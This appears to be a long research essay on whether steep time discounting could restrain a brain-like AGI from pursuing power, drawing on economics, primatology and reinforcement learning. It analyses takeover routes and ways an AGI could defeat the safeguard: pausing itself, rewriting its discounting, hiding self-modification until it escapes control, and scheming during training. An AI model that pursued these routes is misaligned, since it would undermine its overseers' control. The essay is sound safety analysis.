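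The same relationship appears around the world. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) introduced the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which patient people were more likely to save and had more education. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months, adjusting the larger payment four times to find the point where the person would switch. They also asked how willing the person was to wait in general. The researchers chose these questions because they best predicted choices in experiments with real money.

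*Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) used the survey to relate patience to income. Average patience statistically accounted for about 40% of the variation in log income per person between countries. The association was much smaller within countries. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Extra income associated with one standard deviation more patience |
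|---|---|
| Between countries | about 460% |
| Between regions of the same country | about 19% |
| Between individuals in the same country | about 5% |

Measurement error probably explains some of the difference between these figures, because a single person's patience is harder to measure than a country's average. Sunde and colleagues think much of the remaining difference is real. In their economic model, a patient population builds up capital and skills that make everyone more productive, including its impatient members. But they describe their analyses as correlational, and patient populations may differ from impatient ones in ways that no survey captures.

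The figure for individuals is the best human comparison for a single impatient AI in a patient society, and 5% is a small difference. An impatient AI could also benefit from machines and institutions that more patient agents built.

All these studies measure saving and income, which are only one route to power. Impatience directly interferes with saving, which makes people richer only if they leave the money alone. But somebody who wants to run a city has to work at it every day, and much of that work may be enjoyable or profitable at the time.

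### Robert Moses and the forty-year career

Robert Moses, the subject of Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), never won an election but had more influence over public works in New York than any mayor or governor of his time. He drafted the 1924 law that created the Long Island State Park Commission, became its first president, and went on to build parks, beaches and parkways. He kept gaining appointments until he held twelve at once, and he didn't lose the last important one until 1968.

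Moses's strongest base was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body that could sell bonds and repay them from tolls. The state had intended it to build its bridge, pay off the bonds and then close. He drafted changes to the law that let it issue new bonds and spend the money on further projects, so it never had to finish repaying. He also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution prevents states from undermining contracts, so mayors and legislators could no longer take those powers away without the bondholders' agreement.

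Moses probably took over the city's infrastructure by repeatedly using the power he had to win a bit more. He can't have had a forty-year plan in 1924, even if his career resembles one in hindsight, because the Triborough authority did not exist until 1933. Each new post came with staff, money and people who couldn't ignore him. Even the legal changes that protected him for decades soon gave him money to build with and kept the mayor from firing him.

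Bonds were particularly useful because they gave Moses cash to build with immediately, while the investors who bought forty-year bonds waited decades for the toll income. An impatient AI that could borrow would have the same advantage. Even if it didn't care about next decade's income, it could sell that income to somebody who did and spend the proceeds on whatever power was useful today.

Moses's career is weaker evidence about discounting than it might seem. Nobody measured his discount rate, and he may have been very patient but bad-tempered. In his youth he spent years on a failed scheme to reform the city's civil service, so he was clearly capable of working for distant results. His career does make it more plausible that a series of short-term gains can add up to lasting power, but we can't tell how much he would have built if he had been less patient.

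### Chimpanzees that fight for rank

Chimpanzees are a better test because it is much harder to credit them with a long-term plan. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal described a series of power struggles at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. In the summer of 1976, a male called Luit challenged the leader, Yeroen, with displays and fights over about two months. Luit also helped isolate Yeroen by attacking females who spent time with him. After Luit won, Yeroen began supporting a younger male, Nikkie, who became leader the following year. Yeroen then regained some of the mating opportunities he had lost.

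This is hard to explain by discounted benefits alone. A chimpanzee that discounts hyperbolically and will wait 123 seconds for three times as much food would wait two months only for a prize about 85,000 times as large as what it gives up. Mating opportunities are probably not 85,000 times as valuable as a morning without being bitten.

An impatient person or animal can pursue power for years if the campaign is rewarding in itself. A challenger may feel something like satisfaction as soon as a rival retreats or one of the rival's supporters switches sides. A chimpanzee that enjoys winning confrontations will keep seeking them out, and may become leader without ever imagining its life a year ahead.

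However, de Waal thought chimpanzees were often quite strategic, and they do have some foresight. Santino, a male in a Swedish zoo, would collect stones in the morning before visitors arrived and throw them at the visitors later. Chimpanzees may also be more patient about rank than about grapes, just as people are more patient about money than about snacks. Even so, a few hours of foresight is much shorter than the months or years over which these males rose and fell in rank.

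### What keeps a long project going?

If people and chimpanzees don't pursue power only for its discounted benefits, something must be rewarding them while they pursue it. Several kinds of reward could do this, and they have different implications for an AGI.

The simplest explanation is that humans and animals find status rewarding in itself. High rank helped our ancestors have more children, so natural selection could produce a taste for rank even in animals unaware of this benefit. Similarly, squirrels evolved to bury nuts in their first autumn, before they have ever seen a winter, so they prepare for it without having to plan ahead.

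Byrnes gives a similar explanation for why humans want many useful things for their own sake, which is that foresight is often too weak to motivate them. People who can't feel pain, for example, tend to be careless about injuries even when they know they will regret it. He also distinguishes two kinds of status, prestige and dominance. He thinks the desire for prestige comes mainly from wanting other people's approval, while the desire for dominance comes from a different drive that may be strong even in people who care little about approval. The Arnhem chimpanzees seem to have had a strong drive for dominance.

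Byrnes's account of approval is the most relevant to long-term plans. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a reward signal in the human brain that Byrnes calls Approval Reward. It fires most strongly when you are with somebody who is paying attention to you and seems pleased. It also fires when you imagine what your friends or heroes would think, so you can feel proud of yourself when you are alone. Byrnes suspects that it affects most people thousands of times a day.

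Byrnes uses the example of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a very high discount factor can't explain this, because the student has never been a doctor and so has never received that reward. Something must make the chemistry class attractive today, and Byrnes argues that this is almost always Approval Reward. Taking the class makes the student feel like a future doctor, which is something that impresses people.

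Byrnes thinks that people saving up to buy a car in three months are usually enjoying themselves already, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for pleasure later. They are proud of the plan and keep telling their friends about it, or at least imagine doing so. If he is right, they might discount next month's pleasures very steeply and still buy the car.

His evidence for this is mostly everyday observation. One example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. He says people used to assume that anyone who claimed to do this really wanted the salary and status, because a long-term plan with no obvious social reward seemed unlikely. Earning to give became more common once there was a community that admired it.

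But pride may not be necessary. In Byrnes's example of the monster and the jelly bean, an unpleasant thought about tomorrow is enough, and approval plays no part. The thought of being a doctor could likewise be pleasant today, whether or not anyone would be impressed. Researchers could investigate this by comparing people who save in secret with people who tell their friends, although the secret savers might still imagine an audience.

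Commitment devices help people with a different problem. A person may want to save and then repeatedly give in to temptation. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this preference reversal. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered some customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% accepted it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

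A locked account lets a person act on a moment of patience and removes later chances to undo it, but it doesn't make the person more patient. Moses's bond contracts bound other people in a similar way, by keeping future mayors from reversing decisions about his powers. An AGI with human-like discounting could bind itself this way, perhaps by starting a program that would carry out a long plan after the AGI's interest had faded.

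Institutions can make patience almost unnecessary. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880, but the masons could work for their wages without caring when it would be finished. Modern organizations pay people monthly for work whose results may be decades away, and offer promotions every few years to those who want more than a wage. Somebody has to set up the payments, but the people who do the work don't need to be patient.

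A company could use an impatient AI in the same way, by rewarding it for each completed piece of a ten-year project. The AI's short horizon would then do little to limit what the company, or anyone else who controlled the rewards, could achieve with it. An AI that could reward other AIs this way might not need patient helpers either.

### Would an AGI without Approval Reward be held back?

An AGI would have most of these ways of rewarding long projects only if somebody provided them. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function, and he says nobody knows how to do that yet. A medical student may discount the future steeply, but gets pride and praise every week. An AGI with the same discounting and no interest in praise would have only the distant benefit to motivate it, and at 33% a year a benefit 15 years away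 has lost almost 99% of its weight. Discounting might therefore restrain an AGI more than it restrains us, which is an argument for impatience as a safety measure.

Byrnes draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks an AGI without Approval Reward would have preferences about the future and would act to satisfy them. Humans do this too, but he thinks most of us are reluctant to pursue a strange or unpopular plan just because it would work. An AGI with no need for approval would lack that reluctance and would manipulate people whenever that was useful. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) takes such a "ruthless sociopath AI" as the starting point that designers would have to fix.

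The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Byrnes's prediction applies only if nobody has designed a specific mechanism to prevent this kind of planning. Steep discounting of imagined outcomes would be such a mechanism if it worked. His prediction also concerns how an AGI would pursue what it wants, while discounting affects how far ahead those things can be, so an AGI could be completely ruthless about the next ten minutes and still be indifferent to next year.

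What it would do in practice depends on whether discounting reaches its explicit plans or only its learning signal.

| | Discounting reaches explicit plans | Discounting affects only the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| **No Approval Reward** | Ruthless about the near future, with little reason to start a slow scheme unless its steps pay off quickly | Ruthless, and able to pursue distant goals directly |
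| **Approval Reward** | More scrupulous, but may pursue slow schemes that make it proud now | More scrupulous, and able to pursue distant goals for their own sake as well as for pride |

The argument that an AGI would be held back more than humans are applies only to the top left cell. In the top right cell, the thought of the eventual result is attractive enough to get the AGI through chemistry class without pride.

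Humans who care little about approval could show which cell is more realistic, but the evidence is thin. Byrnes believes that sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward. They have a reputation for being lazy and impulsive, which is what we would expect if social rewards normally keep people working on long projects. But Byrnes attributes the impulsiveness to chronically low physiological arousal, which makes people bored and keen on thrills, and which an AGI needn't share. He also mentions a former boss, whom he describes as a high-functioning sociopath, who went on to lead research at a major American university and receive government appointments. This anecdote is weak evidence that a long and successful career is possible without much concern for approval.

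Ambitious people may be unusual in other ways too. Byrnes says his account of human motivation applies less well to unusually "agentic" people, who are quick to take the initiative in pursuing their goals. Moses was surely one of them. The people who gain great power may therefore be those whose motivation is most like that of an AGI without Approval Reward, and we may learn little about either from how the average car buyer behaves.

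Without Approval Reward, an AGI would also be less likely to respect the institutions that limit ambitious humans. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce social norms. This is why most police officers and judges aren't corrupt, and why they have a reasonable chance of catching those who are. Moses bent the rules, but he still depended on other people obeying laws, and he gave up his last post when the state outmanoeuvred him. AGIs with no attachment to norms would follow the rules only as long as doing so benefited them. If they were also very impatient, a punishment next year would not deter them.

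Designers might respond by giving an AGI Approval Reward. This could make it more honest and considerate, but it would also bring back the immediate rewards that let impatient people pursue long projects. An AGI that was proud of being a visionary founder could spend every day building an empire, even if it steeply discounted the empire's future value. Whether it did would depend largely on whose approval it imagined and what those people admired.

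A desire for approval can also become a motive for seeking power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on this question. The pessimist warns that a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues, and that someone who wants to behave in a way that Jesus or a cartoon hero would approve of has no reason to brainwash them. The optimist also points to Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble".

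Steep discounting might help here, though it doesn't help with ambition generally. Discounting imagined outcomes would weaken a wish to be adored in ten years, because that is a preference about the future, but it wouldn't affect pride in being honest today. Steep discounting could therefore remove one of the more frightening effects of Approval Reward and keep the useful part. It would do nothing about an AGI that took pride in being powerful, or one that could get the adoration the same day.

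## Does thinking faster undo the effect of impatience?

Robert Moses needed decades to build his power, and he must have spent much of that time drafting laws, reading budgets and working out whom to pressure. A mind that could do the same thinking a hundred times as fast would need far less time. An AGI that cared about nothing beyond next year might therefore still carry out a plan that would take people decades, so steep discounting would protect us less than it seems to.

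Such speeds are plausible. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said that if human-level AI is possible, so is human-level AI that runs a hundred times faster. The economist Robin Hanson said on the *Jim Rutt Show* that "ems", human minds emulated on computers, would typically run at roughly 1,000 times human speed.

Whether speed undoes impatience depends on whether the AGI discounts over wall-clock time, as the outside world measures it, or subjective time, which measures how much thinking the agent has done. A fast AGI can do a lot of thinking within a half-life of one wall-clock year, but a half-life of one subjective year may pass within days.

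### From time steps to seconds

The textbook agent discounts once per step, however long the step lasts. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) therefore distinguishes physical time from algorithmic time, the number of steps the agent has taken. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which last 10 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second. If engineers let it act 50 times a second without changing γ, the horizon drops to 2 seconds.

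Engineers can keep the horizon fixed in seconds by choosing a discount factor per second and raising it to the power of the step length. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. A factor of 0.5 per second, a half-life of one second, becomes 0.5^0.03, or about 0.98 per step. The table applies the same conversion to an agent that starts with γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds.

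| Step length | Horizon if γ stays at 0.99 | γ that keeps the horizon at about 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 0.90 |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.99 |
| 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 0.999 |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.9999 |

Designers who copied the brain's learning rule and ran it on faster hardware would get a subjective clock by default. At a hundred times human speed, the 0.3-second steps in Byrnes's model would take 3 milliseconds, and half-lives of about a second, like those of dopamine neurons in mice, would shrink to about 10 milliseconds. Code that discounted imagined outcomes would more likely use wall-clock time, because it would get its delays from the AGI's beliefs about when things will happen. The same AGI could therefore discount by subjective time in its learning signal and by wall-clock time in its planning.

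A brain-like AGI might also have a sense of time that matches neither clock. *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) describes simulated agents that perceive time on a different scale when their memory is limited. The shape of their discounting depends on the model they use to predict the future. If an AGI worked this way, giving it more memory could change how impatient it was, even if γ stayed the same.

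### A half-life of one year at a hundred times human speed

Suppose an AGI thinks 100 times as fast as a human and discounts future benefits with a half-life of one year. If it discounts by wall-clock time, it can do 100 subjective years of thinking before a benefit loses half its value. If it discounts by subjective time, the half-life is only 3.65 calendar days. The longest delay it would accept for even an enormous prize, about 100 half-lives, is then about a year instead of a century.

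Most plans involve waiting as well as thinking. Suppose a plan needs C years of thinking at human speed and W years of waiting for the outside world, one after the other. An agent that thinks s times as fast as a human finishes it in W + C/s years. If its half-life is h years, the number of half-lives that pass is

(W + C/s) / h on a wall clock, and

(sW + C) / h on a subjective clock.

If the AGI discounts by wall-clock time, thinking faster shortens the time spent thinking but not the time spent waiting. If it discounts by subjective time, the thinking is discounted as much as before, and the waiting lasts s times as many half-lives. The table gives the number of half-lives for three plans when the half-life h is one year and the speedup s is 100.

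| Plan | Human speed | 100 times human speed, wall clock | 100 times human speed, subjective clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years of thinking, no waiting | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 30 years of thinking, 2 years of waiting | 32 | 2.3 | 230 |
| 2 years of thinking, 30 years of waiting | 32 | about 30 | about 3,000 |

At human speed, an agent would carry out the plan with 30 years of thinking and two years of waiting only for a prize more than four billion times as large as what it gives up. If the fast agent discounts by wall-clock time, it would do so for a prize five times as large, so here thinking faster does undo the effect of impatience. If it discounts by subjective time, the prize would have to be about 10⁶⁹ times as large, so thinking faster makes it less likely to try.

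The reversal follows from the rule that waiting is worthwhile only while a reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) find this rule in economics, biology and machine learning, and point out that slower growth affects the decision in the same way as steeper discounting. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, everything outside it seems to grow at a hundredth of the usual rate. If it discounts by subjective time, it will make the same choices about waiting as a human-speed mind that discounts 100 times as steeply.

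Some reasons to hurry depend on wall-clock time, however fast the agent thinks. One is the risk of losing later rewards, which Tannira and Bettencourt consider the most important source of discounting. If there is a 50% chance each year that operators will switch the AGI off for good, its discounting from that risk has a half-life of one wall-clock year at any thinking speed. If this risk were its only reason to hurry, the AGI would get the full benefit of thinking faster.

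### What speed cannot shorten

A plan always takes at least W years of wall-clock time, so a lot depends on how much waiting a takeover would require. De Asis and Sutton observe that physical systems keep changing while an agent decides what to do. But the agent often has to wait for those systems too.

In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) give a small-scale example of this. They trained neural networks to control a simulated rotating detonation engine, an experimental engine in which combustion waves race around a ring-shaped chamber. In a laboratory engine, a wave takes about 180 microseconds to go round. Holme and colleagues think a small network on specialized chips could make decisions thousands of times a second, but they expect the fuel injection hardware to be a tighter limit, and a faster network would help little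 once the valves are the slowest part.

The same is true of larger projects. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach the strength that builders usually plan for, and a study of whether patients relapse within five years takes at least five years. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, thinking 100 times as fast shortens it to 13 months. Thinking 1,000 times as fast saves only another month.

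People would also slow an AGI down. It could talk to a million of them at once and might win supporters much faster than any politician, but each person would still need time to sleep, read the messages and decide whom to trust, and a court or parliament might take months to act. Opponents would also respond in ways the AGI couldn't fully predict, so it would have to see what they did before choosing its next move.

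However, more thinking can also reduce the waiting. An AGI with a subjective century to think could look for one experiment that makes ten others unnecessary, or run all ten at once. It could buy a factory instead of building one. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, or less, even without AI improving its own design. He thinks running a human-level system faster and making a million cooperating copies would be enough. But that forecast is about how quickly such an AI could appear, and the AI would still need machines to act in the world.

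How long an AGI would have to wait therefore depends on its route to power. An AGI that had to build its own industrial base would probably need years, given Binder's doubling time of about a year. One that only had to break into computers and deceive a few people might need days.

A half-life of one wall-clock year would deter neither, because a few years are only a few half-lives. But with the original proposal's ten-minute half-life, a week of unavoidable waiting lasts about 1,000 half-lives, however fast the AGI thinks. Wall-clock discounting this steep would deter the AGI unless it found a takeover route with almost no waiting, which means less than about 17 hours for a prize of 10³⁰.

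### What if the rest of the world speeds up?

AI might also make experiments and construction faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Suppose it takes exactly ten years. A technology that would have been 100 years away is then only ten away, so a plan that depends on it becomes much more attractive to an agent that discounts by wall-clock time.

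But for an agent that thinks 100 times as fast as we do and discounts by subjective time, those ten years would feel like 1,000, so technology would seem to advance ten times more slowly than it does for us. Slow routes to power become more attractive to such an agent only if the world speeds up by a larger factor than its thinking does.

Hanson estimates that an economy of ems would double roughly every month, compared with about every 15 years for ours today. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 83 subjective years in that month. Although the economy would be growing 180 times as fast as ours, to the em it would seem to grow less than a fifth as fast as ours does to us.

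Today's economy grows almost fast enough to give an investor with a half-life of 14 years a reason to save. An em with the same half-life in subjective years that could earn only the economy's growth rate on its savings would do better to spend everything now, because about six half-lives would pass each time the economy doubled.

But ems can also run slowly. A copy of the same em at human speed would have a discounting half-life of 14 calendar years, so it would have a strong reason to invest money that doubles every month. Becker's result about patient households suggests that the slow copies would eventually own most of the capital. Designers who relied on their AGI discounting in subjective time would therefore have to worry about its slowest copy as well as its fastest.

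Discounting by subjective time also does less to deter an AGI from seeking power by digital means. If it thinks 100 times as fast, it may find and exploit weaknesses in other computers almost 100 times as fast, so the number of subjective hours it needs hardly changes. Thinking faster would then make routes that depend on factories or elections less attractive, but leave hacking about as attractive as before.

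### Stopping the clock

Another weakness of a subjective clock is that the agent may be able to slow it. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that under relativity there is no absolute measure of elapsed time. An AGI that wanted less time to pass for itself could travel at close to the speed of light or move near a black hole. To fit a ten-year wait into ten minutes, it would have to slow its own time by a factor of more than 500,000.

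A computer program can get the same effect by having itself suspended for ten years. If it discounts by subjective time, the suspended years don't count, and a reward that arrives soon after it resumes keeps nearly all of its value. The plan would have to continue without it, perhaps run by a simpler program or some well-paid employees, and somebody might delete the AGI in the meantime. An AGI that could solve those problems could pursue a ten-year plan even if its discounting had a half-life of ten minutes.

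The standard formula for adding up rewards makes this slightly worse. De Asis and Sutton note that it gives full weight to the first reward after a decision, however long the agent had to wait for it. If an AGI suspended itself for ten years and received its reward in the first step after waking, it would not discount that reward at all.

De Asis and Sutton's correction discounts that first reward too, according to the time actually elapsed. They tested it on a simulated robot arm whose steps varied in length, with an occasional delay of about a second. With both versions properly tuned, the corrected one never did worse than the standard one and sometimes did significantly better. In an AGI, discounting every reward by elapsed wall-clock time would remove the incentive to pause. The designers would then need a clock that the AGI couldn't tamper with, as in the proposal for an oracle with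 a deadline.

### Which clock would designers choose?

If an AGI discounts by a subjective clock, every increase in speed makes it more impatient by our clock. That might make it safer, but it soon becomes too impatient to work with people. An AGI with the original ten-minute half-life, running at 100 times human speed, would go through a whole half-life if somebody on the phone hesitated for six seconds before answering. The ten-minute call in the 2019 post would last 100 half-lives, so the AGI would probably hang up long before it could either set off a plan to take over the world or order more wire for the paperclips.

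Longer half-lives have the same problem. If the half-life is one subjective day, 50 half-lives pass during a twelve-hour experiment. The AGI would discount the result to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its full value, so it would have practically no reason to start the experiment. A company that had paid for a fast AI researcher would want to fix this, and the obvious way is to lengthen the half-life until the AGI is willing to wait for the result.

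Engineers already adjust γ to the length of a time step. Holme and colleagues first chose how far ahead their engine controllers should look in physical time, then set γ to 1 − (step length / horizon). With a horizon of 10 time units, a controller that acted every 8 units had a γ of 0.2, while one that acted every quarter of a unit had a γ of 0.975. The controllers trained better this way than with the same γ for every step length.

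Even with γ retuned, an agent that takes very short steps has trouble learning which actions are good, because each action makes little difference to the total reward. Tallec and colleagues found that standard methods based on estimating the value of each action failed for this reason even when they adjusted γ correctly. They got much more robust results by having the agent learn separately how much better or worse each action is per unit of time. Holme and colleagues made learning easier by letting the controller follow the waves around the engine, so it could act less often. A brain-like AGI might have less difficulty, because its lasting concepts can connect a decision to a result many steps later.

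Designers who want useful work from a fast AGI will therefore probably make it discount by something close to wall-clock time, and the argument about fast thinking then holds for any plan that is mostly thought. Suppose they choose a half-life of one week so that the AGI will wait for its customers to reply. At 100 times human speed, it can do almost two years of thinking in that week. To deter a takeover, they would have to compare the half-life with the shortest time that the necessary events in the outside world could take. Comparing it with the time people would take to plan the same takeover would be very misleading.

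## Could an AGI be kept impatient and still be useful?

Even a well-chosen half-life protects people only while it stays unchanged. An AGI capable enough to be dangerous could probably edit its own code or write a successor, and its owners might lengthen the half-life because customers want more ambitious work.

A commenter on the 2019 post that proposed a short half-life predicted that any competent AGI would notice this artificial limit thwarting its goals and work to remove it. The author replied that the impatience is part of the goal. An AI that wants results now won't make itself more patient, because it would then get fewer results now. Whether this reply works depends on the shape of the discount curve.

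### Exponential discounters have little reason to change

Suppose an AGI values a reward half as much for each day of delay, and tomorrow it will choose between 10 paperclips immediately and 15 a day later. Today those options are worth 5 and 3.75 paperclips to it. If it keeps its discount rate, tomorrow it will compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10, which is what it wants today. If it makes itself perfectly patient tonight, tomorrow it will wait for the 15, a loss of 1.25 paperclips by its present standards.

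Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which agents are in this position. They let an agent use different discount weights at different ages, and write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent sticks to its plans in every possible environment if and only if

dₜᵏ = αₖ × dₜ¹ for every t from k onwards.

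In words, the later weights must be the original weights multiplied by a constant, αₖ, which doesn't affect any choice. If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition. The table applies the theorem to several rules.

| Discounting rule | Does the agent stick to its plans? |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes |
| Full weight until a fixed date, none afterwards | Yes |
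| Full weight for the next H steps, none afterwards | Not always |
| Hyperbolic | Not always |
| Exponential, with a half-life that designers lengthen over time | Not always |

The oracle with a deadline therefore has stable preferences, but an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead does not. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a prize at any step, and the prize grows slightly with each step the agent waits. If the agent counts only the present step and the next one, it prefers to wait one step. At the next step it prefers to wait again, so it never collects the prize.

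The last row of the table is the plan in the 2019 post. A prototype that knows its designers will lengthen its half-life also knows that its later self will make choices it dislikes now, but steep discounting limits how much this matters to it. If its half-life is one day and the change is 30 days away, everything after the change accounts for less than a billionth of the value it places on its future, so it would give up at most about a tenth of a millisecond's output to prevent the change. With only one day's notice, up to half of that value would be at stake, so the designers could avoid resistance by announcing changes early.

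This indifference has a drawback. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent may want to change its own goals if others can see the change and will treat it better as a result. For example, it might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail. If lenders trusted only patient borrowers, an impatient AGI could arrange to become patient next month in return for cash today, and it would hardly care what its patient self did afterward.

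The argument for stability also assumes that discounting affects the AGI's explicit plans. If it affects only the learning signal, the AGI may find a ten-year plan attractive and see its low γ as a defect that will gradually reduce its enthusiasm for the plan. It would then have a good reason to raise γ, and the commenter would be right.

### Hyperbolic discounters do

A hyperbolic agent can foresee its own preference reversals. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t) and will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to it, but on Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16. On Monday, it would therefore give up a reward of up to 2 to commit itself to the 30.

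An AGI could instead rewrite its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10. The AGI therefore waits for the 30, as it preferred to do on Monday.

The rewrite also makes the AGI more patient every day. Compared with an immediate reward, a reward t days away now has the weight

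(1 + m)/(1 + m + t),

which is one half when t = 1 + m. The delay that halves a reward's value therefore grows by one day per day. The same is true of an AGI that starts with human-like hyperbolic discounting and a "half-life" of ten minutes. A year after rewriting itself, it would need a delay of about a year to halve a reward's value, and after ten years it would need a delay of about ten years. A single edit on its first morning would remove nearly all the impatience its designers had given it.

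The AGI might not make the edit. Its designers may have blocked access to the relevant code, or it may dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy also list some less comforting reasons. The AGI might control its later self by making it less intelligent or feeding it bad information, so that it trusts the old plan more than its own judgement. It might be too busy seizing resources to spare a few nanoseconds. Or it might put off the edit until it had escaped human control, to avoid alarming its programmers, in which case testers would learn little from seeing no sign of self-modification.

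Hyperbolic impatience can also fade without any edit. Suppose an agent cares equally about rewards at every delay, but its forecasts contain random errors whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. It should then rely less on distant forecasts and more on what happens on average. Under standard assumptions, the best weight for a forecast at delay D is 1/(1 + αD), where α depends on how noisy the forecasts are. This is the hyperbolic curve, even though the agent doesn't prefer early rewards. As its forecasts improve, α falls and the agent behaves more patiently.

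### Successors and helpers

An AGI that can't edit itself may still build or hire other AIs. If an exponential discounter designed a successor, it would want the successor to discount in the same way, since any other rate would lead to choices the designer considers wrong.

An impatient AGI would be much less careful than a patient one about which AIs it uses as helpers. Suppose an AGI with a half-life of one day can use a patient AI that will raise its output by 1% today and take over the world in a month. Everything after day 30 makes up less than a billionth of the value it places on its future, so it would accept the help even if it fully understood what the helper was going to do. Designers who rely on impatience would therefore also have to restrict which AIs the AGI can build, buy or give access to its computers.

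An AGI that discounts hyperbolically would have a reason to prefer patient helpers. It wants its present discount weights to govern future decisions, so its ideal helper would measure every delay from the day of the helper's creation. That helper would become more patient over time, just as an AGI that had rewritten itself would.

### Short-term training can produce long-term goals

Self-modification matters only if training produces an impatient agent. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith argues that short-term rewards don't guarantee short-term goals. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn that goal, or it could learn to maximize gold coins over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward, and then training can't directly correct the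 second.

Carlsmith compares this with evolution. Natural selection has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured people for their effects a trillion years from now, but some people try to influence events that far in the future. Learning within a single lifetime is an even closer comparison for a brain-like AGI. Dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards with half-lives of around a second. If human neurons are at all similar, then such steep discounting is compatible with people making plans that extend beyond their own deaths, such as wills.

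Developers may also misjudge the time horizon their training encourages. Carlsmith calls the period over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences the "incentivized episode", and warns that it can be longer than what developers call an episode. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues ran experiments in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, a short-sighted agent should take the 1. Agents trained with a simple policy gradient method, which adjusts behaviour directly, learned to do this. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm gave no weight to rewards from future days.

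This probably happens because, during a run of generous days, the agent keeps receiving 10 units for the previous day's generosity and credits them to what it is doing today. A brain-like AGI would also learn by estimating value, so the Q-learning result is probably the more relevant one. Setting γ to zero would not prove that its training was short-sighted.

Selection between AIs can also lengthen the time horizon. If a company trained many AGIs on ten-minute tasks and kept those with the happiest customers after a year, it would favour any AGI that sacrificed some reward now to please customers later. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the training itself, but it could still matter if companies repeated it for many generations.

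The computer scientists Barak and Edelman are more optimistic. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), they argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal correlates with the short-term objective. They describe an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once deployed, it also writes the tests for its own future code. It could give up some reward now by writing a faulty test that its later code would pass easily. They expect it won't, because training rewarded it for each task separately.

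Barak and Edelman draw a comparison with GPT-3, which learned to predict one word or part of a word at a time. GPT-3 could make its whole output predictable by repeating "blah" forever, since after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is almost certain, but it doesn't do this. The example is good evidence that a system trained for short-term success need not pursue long-term success, but GPT-3 did very little planning of any kind. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training on short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

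Some people in online debates about alignment go further than Carlsmith and consider a capable but short-sighted planner unnatural. They argue that an AI learns general skills for making things happen, which work as well for next year as for the next minute. They expect that a search for programs that reason well about the long term would find almost only programs with long-term goals. The usual reply is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an AI could understand the next decade perfectly and still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute.

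Both sides can be right, because the reply shows that such a planner is possible, while the objection is about how likely training is to find one. A brain-like design partly avoids this problem, since its designers could program the discounting of imagined outcomes themselves instead of hoping that the AGI learns it.

### Would customers accept a short horizon?

Thornley's warning that impatient agents are less useful applies most obviously to long projects. If an AGI discounts rewards with a half-life of one day and its only reward comes at the end of a year-long project, that reward has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ at the start, and the AGI won't do any work for it. Carlsmith expects strong pressure to train AIs with longer-term goals, because people want things like the highest possible profit by next year.

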